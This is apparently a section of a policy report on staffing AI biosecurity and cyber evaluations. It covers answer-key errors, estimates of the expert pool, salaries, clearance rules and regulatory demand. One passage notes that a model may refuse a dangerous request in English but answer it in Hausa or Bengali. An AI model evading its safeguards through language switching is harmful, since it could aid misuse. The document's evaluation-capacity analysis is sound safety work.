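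### When models outscore the experts

The correction moves AI graders' scores towards those experts would have given, so it helps only if the experts are right. SecureBio faced this problem with its virology test. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, outperforming 94% of the virologists in their own specialities. In a few cases, models consistently disagreed with the answer key. SecureBio began to ask how to measure progress once expert knowledge "stops being a reliable yardstick."

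Errors in an answer key can reverse the ranking of two models. For example, suppose the experts who wrote the key were wrong on 10% of the questions. A model that answers every question correctly would score 90%, while a model that makes the same mistakes as the experts would score 100%. An AI grader would work faster, but it would repeat any errors in the rubric that experts wrote for it.

Disagreement between the models and the answer key is still useful for deciding what to recheck. If several models choose the same "wrong" answer, either the key is wrong or the models have learned the same mistake from similar training data. If this happened on 16 of the 322 questions, five specialists spending an hour each on every disputed question would need 80 hours in total, compared with 1,610 for the whole test. The specialists should see both answers and the reasons for each, without knowing which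 came from a model.

A panel of specialists would know more about each technique than the virologists who wrote the answer key. But the right specialists may be hard to find or may have written the questions themselves, and a panel can't correct a mistake that the whole field makes.

An experiment can settle a disputed answer. In ABC-Bench's laboratory check, sequencing the DNA showed whether the robot script was right, so nobody had to judge it by eye. If testing each of the 16 disputed answers took a trained scientist 40 hours, including repeats, the total would be 640 hours, eight times the panel's. The scientist would also have to be skilled enough to rule out poor technique as the cause of a failure. Some questions still couldn't be tested, because nobody can recreate the original failed experiment or because the work requires a high-containment laboratory. Buying unpublished measurements,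 as OpenAI did from Velocity Bio, avoids some of this work when a suitable dataset exists.

Benchmarks that take their answers from new publications need little extra expert time because other scientists have already done the research. *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026) describes a biology benchmark that uses the date each paper entered PubMed, a database of biomedical research, to reduce the chance that models have already seen the answers. A language model compares each response with the reference answer, and three experts checked that it did so reliably. However, the questions become less useful as new models train on the papers, and papers seldom record the tacit knowledge that troubleshooting tests are meant to measure.

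The value of this effort depends on the decision it informs. If a model is already far above the threshold for helping novices, correcting 16 answers won't change what the developer should do, and specialists' time is better spent assessing whether a model could help experts create a new kind of threat. That question has no answer key, and nobody can safely build the threat to see whether it works, so evaluators have to rely on harmless stand-ins and the judgement of a few specialists, whom an AI grader can't yet replace.

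## How many qualified people there are and who competes for them

None of the evaluations described so far includes an estimate of how many people could have done the expert work. *The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that such people are permanently rare, but it doesn't give a number either. It claims that skill at evaluating AI is roughly log-normal within any profession, with most people towards the low end and a thin tail of very capable ones. This pattern is expected if several separate abilities multiply together. The "1%" in the paper's label depends entirely on the chosen cut-off.

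SecureBio recruited 68 contributors to its virology test, which gives a rough check. If all of them were in the top 1% of virologists, there would be at least 6,800 virologists, and many more if SecureBio missed most of that top group. If some were not, then people outside the top 1% can write useful questions.

### Proxies for the pool

The obvious proxies for the number of qualified people all include some of the wrong people. A virology society's membership includes students, retired scientists and people who study plant viruses, and leaves out virologists who never joined. A count of staff trained for high-containment laboratories is a better measure of hands-on skill, but it includes maintenance and animal-care workers. Surveys of the biosecurity workforce cover many policy specialists who have never run an experiment.

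Counting cyber experts by advanced offensive-security certificates leaves out capable hackers who never took the exam. When CAISI, the US government's testing centre, advertised for an offensive-cyber specialist, it asked for a degree and experience in work such as developing exploits, but not a certificate.

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had roughly 100 employees. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, besides its policy and operations teams, so its total is probably higher. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that AISI had more than three times as many staff as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI would therefore have had fewer than 34 staff if AISI had 100, or fewer than 50 if AISI had 150.

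Most of these people aren't virologists or hackers. AISI's chemical and biological team includes machine-learning researchers, software engineers, behavioural scientists and policy specialists, but AISI doesn't say how many of the team are virologists. SecureBio's AI team tripled in 2025, but Mueller and Donoughe don't give its new size.

Evaluators could produce a better estimate by comparing their lists of experts, much as ecologists estimate an animal population by catching it twice. If one organisation has used *n*₁ experts, another has used *n*₂, and *m* names appear on both lists, the size of the pool is roughly

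N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose a second organisation had used 60 virologists. If 20 of them were also among SecureBio's 68, the pool would be about 204 people. If only two were, it would be about 2,040. The organisations could protect their experts' privacy by comparing scrambled names.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. In a field that recruits by referral, it usually does, so the estimate would be too low. Mueller and Donoughe also report that SecureBio recruits expert baselines for AI developers, so some lists would overlap because SecureBio drew up both.

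### Who is hiring

AI developers want domain experts for their own safety teams. Anthropic (2026) advertised in July for a biologist to design evaluations and help build the systems that detect misuse. OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* calls for at least eight years of technical experience with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The person hired will also invite known experts from the same pool to join the company's "bio bounty", which rewards outside researchers for their findings.

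Companies that sell evaluations are hiring too. LatchBio's *Member of Technical Staff, Virology* (2026) says the firm has about 100 people and sells to AI developers and drug companies. LatchBio wants a virologist to lead a virology benchmark, and the candidate must have worked in high-containment laboratories, have used AI models and be able to program. If LatchBio finds that person, its benchmark may become a serious competitor to SecureBio's test. Lila Sciences, which develops AI for scientific research, is also recruiting its own safety staff through *Senior/ Principal Research Scientist, AI Safety, Biological/ Physical Sciences* (2026).

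Data companies such as Scale AI and Mercor compete for qualified experts, hiring them for a few hours at a time. They pay people with doctorates to write and grade training material for AI developers, which is similar to writing benchmark questions and rubrics. A virologist with one free evening a week has time for only one of these jobs. Traditional employers, including drug companies, universities and security consultancies, want most of the experts' remaining time.

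Governments are looking for the same skills. The AI Security Institute advertised for a *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, with a deadline of 6 September. In the US, CAISI advertised in May for a *Biologist, Lead for Large Language Model Chemical-Biological Security Evaluations*. OpenAI had also advertised for a *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks*, to study the most severe threats, but that posting has since closed.

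| Employer | Post | Advertised annual pay | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Lead biologist for language-model evaluations | $121,785 to $197,200 | May 2026 |
| AI Security Institute | Virologist | £65,000 to £145,000 | Deadline September 2026 |
| LatchBio | Virologist | $180,000 or more, plus equity | July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Biosafety red-teaming specialist | $158,400 to $320,000, plus equity | Undated |
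| Lila Sciences | Senior or principal AI safety scientist | $268,000 to $384,000 | April 2026 |
| Anthropic | Biological safety scientist | $300,000 to $405,000 | July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Researcher on biological and chemical risks | $310,000 to $460,000, plus equity | Closed by August 2026 |

The top salary CAISI offers is about $100,000 below the lowest Anthropic offers. AISI's top salary is about $195,000 at the exchange rate in the New York Times article, or roughly $224,000 with its employer pension contribution. Anthropic's lowest salary is still a third higher than that. San Francisco is expensive and the posts differ in seniority, but the gaps look too large for a sense of public duty to outweigh easily.

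Non-profits probably have the same problem. SecureBio offered $130,000 to $150,000 for a *Metagenomics Scientist*, at most half of Anthropic's minimum. That job was in the disease-surveillance division, so SecureBio's AI team may pay more.

Anthropic's offers have also risen. Its *Research/Engineer Scientist, CBRN (Bio/Chem)* (2025) offered $280,000 to $340,000 for a similar post in July 2025. Its *Biological Safety Research Scientist* (2026) offered $300,000 to $320,000 in April, and by July the maximum for a post with the same title was $405,000, an increase of 27% in under three months. The increase is consistent with a tight market, but since the minimum stayed the same, Anthropic may instead have decided to consider more senior people.

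Ordinary virology jobs pay far less than AISI or Anthropic. One Nucleus, a British life-sciences network, listed a public-health post studying viruses, including those that cause haemorrhagic fevers, with pay starting at £33,422, or about $45,000. AISI's lowest salary is nearly twice that, and Anthropic's lowest is more than six times that.

The public-health job's salary doesn't prove that virologists are plentiful, because the job is more junior and public pay scales respond slowly to shortages. Still, AI companies seem to be paying for an unusual combination of biology, programming and knowledge of AI. A virologist without the other two skills probably can't earn $300,000, so an evaluator who supplies those skills could afford to hire one.

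### Moves between evaluators and developers

People move between evaluators and developers in both directions, despite these differences in pay. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang went to OpenAI, as might be expected given the pay, but several prominent people have gone from developers to evaluators. Transformer reports that Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, is head of AI safety at CAISI. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, previously led OpenAI's governance team.

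According to The New York Times, many of AISI's staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies to do what some of them called a government "tour of duty". But such service is temporary, and the article describes recruiting as a challenge. These examples are also weak evidence about the supply of domain experts, because they mostly involve AI researchers and policy specialists. A virologist who leaves a university for Anthropic reduces the pool of independent question writers as much as one who leaves an evaluator.

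Experts who join an AI developer still use their skills, but they can no longer serve as independent reviewers. Anthropic's biologist, for example, will design evaluations and may have better access to the models than any outsider has.

### Who can take a government job

CAISI's job requirements exclude many people regardless of pay. Its lead biologist and its cyber specialist must both already hold a current top-secret clearance. The lead biologist also needs a year's experience with chemical and biological security evaluations of AI systems. Even an expert university virologist can't apply without both the clearance and that experience.

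AISI is more flexible because it will sponsor a new recruit's clearance, but the virologist has to pass two levels of vetting, and the higher one typically requires around ten years of UK residence. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* notes that these rules can prevent newer arrivals from sharing their knowledge in classified settings. It also notes that rigid promotion structures cause frustration.

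The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advertises jobs attacking the safeguards of AI models at the same salaries but without requiring the higher level of vetting for everyone. Splitting off the parts of a virologist's job that don't involve classified material might also widen the choice of candidates.

The "severe shortage of candidates" cited in the US hiring notices is weak evidence that qualified people are scarce, because NIST, CAISI's parent agency, used the same sentence to recruit a synthetic biologist for work on laboratory measurement. The wording comes from a legal power that lets the agency hire without ranking applicants.

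About five months after advertising for a lead biologist, CAISI (which now calls itself CAISSI) stated on its careers page of 30 September that none of its six teams was hiring, including the biology and cyber teams. It may have filled its posts, but money is a likely constraint. Transformer put CAISSI's funding for the year at about $15 million and AISI's at almost six times as much.

The centre has had problems with funding and leadership all year. In January, FedScoop (2026) quoted the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, saying that it could "certainly benefit from more resources". CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warned that the administration's proposed budget cuts threatened the centre's expertise. The White House removed one director after four days, and the next resigned after three months (Morris, *Federal AI Standards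 Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*). These problems would give an expert with an offer from Anthropic good reason to hesitate before joining the centre.

### Demand from laws and promises

Bengio and colleagues found in February that most risk management by AI companies was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law. The new rules and promises could increase demand for evaluators, but not all of them require expertise in viruses or hacking.

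Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, agree that their evaluation teams will combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk they are testing. The risks covered include biological and cyber risks. A doctorate or three years of relevant work is one indication that someone is qualified. Signatories also agree to use qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions, including when a developer has searched early and still can't find anyone suitable. A shortage of experts can therefore excuse developers from independent evaluation, which gives them little reason to help end the shortage.

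Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor with no scientific training can verify that a company ran the tests it had promised, on the right model and before release, but only a domain expert can judge whether the tests were good. The bill's effect on demand for virologists and security professionals will therefore depend mostly on how closely auditors examine the quality of the tests.

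California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of auditors for AI systems in general, so the people on it might specialise in hiring software or credit scoring. A registry could help a developer find an auditor, but being listed wouldn't show that someone could assess a biological test.

A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would require frontier developers to have a licensed auditor, although they wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. According to Transformer, nobody had introduced the bill by July. The draft would also authorise $100 million for CAISI, which could then compete with the auditors for staff.

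Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but they set no quota for biologists or security professionals. They have approached METR and Apollo Research, among others, and neither is known for virology. The promise may therefore increase demand for AI researchers first. If the embedded teams later have to check biological results, they will need to hire specialists or borrow them from organisations such as SecureBio.

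### Too few experts, or too few available ones

The best-documented evaluations took little expert work. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, writing and reviewing the Virology Capabilities Test took at most about 3,900 hours. The human baselines for ABC-Bench and TroubleshootingBench took about 330 hours combined, and grading Amazon's attack plans took 1,400 to 2,100 hours if each plan needed half an hour. The total is 5,600 to 6,300 hours, or three to four people working full time for a year.

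If five developers each commissioned their own version of all four every year, they would need around 30,000 hours of work a year, or 17 full-time experts, which is a small number for several professions to supply between them. But experts with other jobs can't usually work full time on evaluations. If each gave 30 hours a year, the same work would need 1,000 people. Whether there is a shortage therefore depends heavily on how much time organisers can get from each expert.

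Some of the jobs on offer exclude experts who want to keep running a laboratory. AISI wants its virologist for at least nine days a fortnight, and LatchBio requires full-time work in its San Francisco office. CAISI once invited experts to register interest in other arrangements, including work as guest researchers, which would suit academics better. Paying a university for one or two days a week of an expert's time could be a cheap way to increase the supply, and it would also keep the expert's practical skills up to date.

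SecureBio's experience supports the view that many qualified people are available but haven't been asked. It found dozens of virologists through cold emails and one conference, and few of them seem to have been looking for this kind of work. How strong this evidence is depends on the response rate. If SecureBio had to write to 200 virologists to get 68, many more are probably willing, but if it had to write to 5,000, most of the profession isn't interested.

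Some skills are also scarce regardless of pay. According to AI Frontiers, scientists need specialised training and continuing medical surveillance before they can work with the most dangerous pathogens. These rules help keep the knowledge from people who might misuse it, but they also limit how many people can test whether an AI model has it. Evaluation organisations can't solve this by offering higher pay, at least not within a year or two. Relaxing the rules to train more evaluators would not be worth the added risk of misuse.

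I think the second explanation, that experts exist but few are asked, cleared, paid or willing, fits most of the work described so far. People with a doctorate or less wrote the ordinary virology questions, provided the human baselines and graded the attack plans, and organisers found them when they tried. In cyber, consultancies already sell offensive-security work by the hour, although few professionals can spend a month on a single timed task.

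The first explanation fits tests of whether a model could help an expert create a new kind of threat. SecureBio's hardest questions already depend on knowledge that only a handful of people have. A trial with experts as participants would demand even more of them. One on the scale of Active Site's would need 22,600 hours of their time, most of what all five developers would use in the example above. As models improve, more of the important questions will be of this kind, and the shortage of knowledge will matter more.

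Employers could test these explanations with information they already have. Lack of knowledge may well be the problem if a well-paid post that requires no clearance attracts two qualified applicants, but not if it attracts 50. Employers would reveal more by publishing the number of qualified applicants for each post, and why the preferred candidates declined, than by repeating that the shortage is severe.

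### Countries and languages that are missing

Most of the advertised jobs are in San Francisco, New York, Washington or London. CAISI employs only US citizens. AISI's application form for its virologist job asks whether applicants are citizens of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, although AISI says it may be able to hire people of any nationality. Anthropic and LatchBio sponsor visas, so a foreign virologist may find it easier to work for a company than for a government trying to check that company's claims.

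The New York Times lists institutes similar to AISI in Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore, but none in Africa or Latin America. A new institute elsewhere could hire excellent specialists and still have little work for them if it can't get models to test. In April, AISI was the only government body outside the US to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing.

Evaluators outside this circle sometimes reuse its experts' scores. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Laboratory based part of its warning threshold for biology on an expert score of 60.5% from WMDP, an American benchmark. For another test, on predicting whether proteins are toxic, it provisionally set expert performance at 80%. Reusing a baseline saves a lot of time, but it means Chinese and American developers may rely on the same few people's answers.

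*On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) attributes the lack of regional benchmarks in general to a different barrier. It argues that local specialists can't contribute because they lack skills in machine-learning engineering, statistics and software operations, and that no amount of money will help while this remains true. The claim about money seems too pessimistic, since money can pay for engineers to work with the specialists, as SecureBio's engineers did with its virologists.

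Language adds to the shortage. A model might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Hausa or Bengali, and a grader who reads only English couldn't tell whether the answer would work. Machine translation helps, but it can obscure the technical details that determine whether a procedure is sound. Evaluators need at least a few specialists who know both the science and the language.

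Some of those specialists have experience that is hard to get in London or San Francisco. Lassa fever, for example, is endemic in Nigeria, and scientists there work with patients and samples that most Western virologists never see. A Nigerian virologist can't take CAISI's job and would normally need about ten years in Britain to pass the vetting for AISI's job, but could write harmless troubleshooting questions from Lagos without a visa or a clearance.
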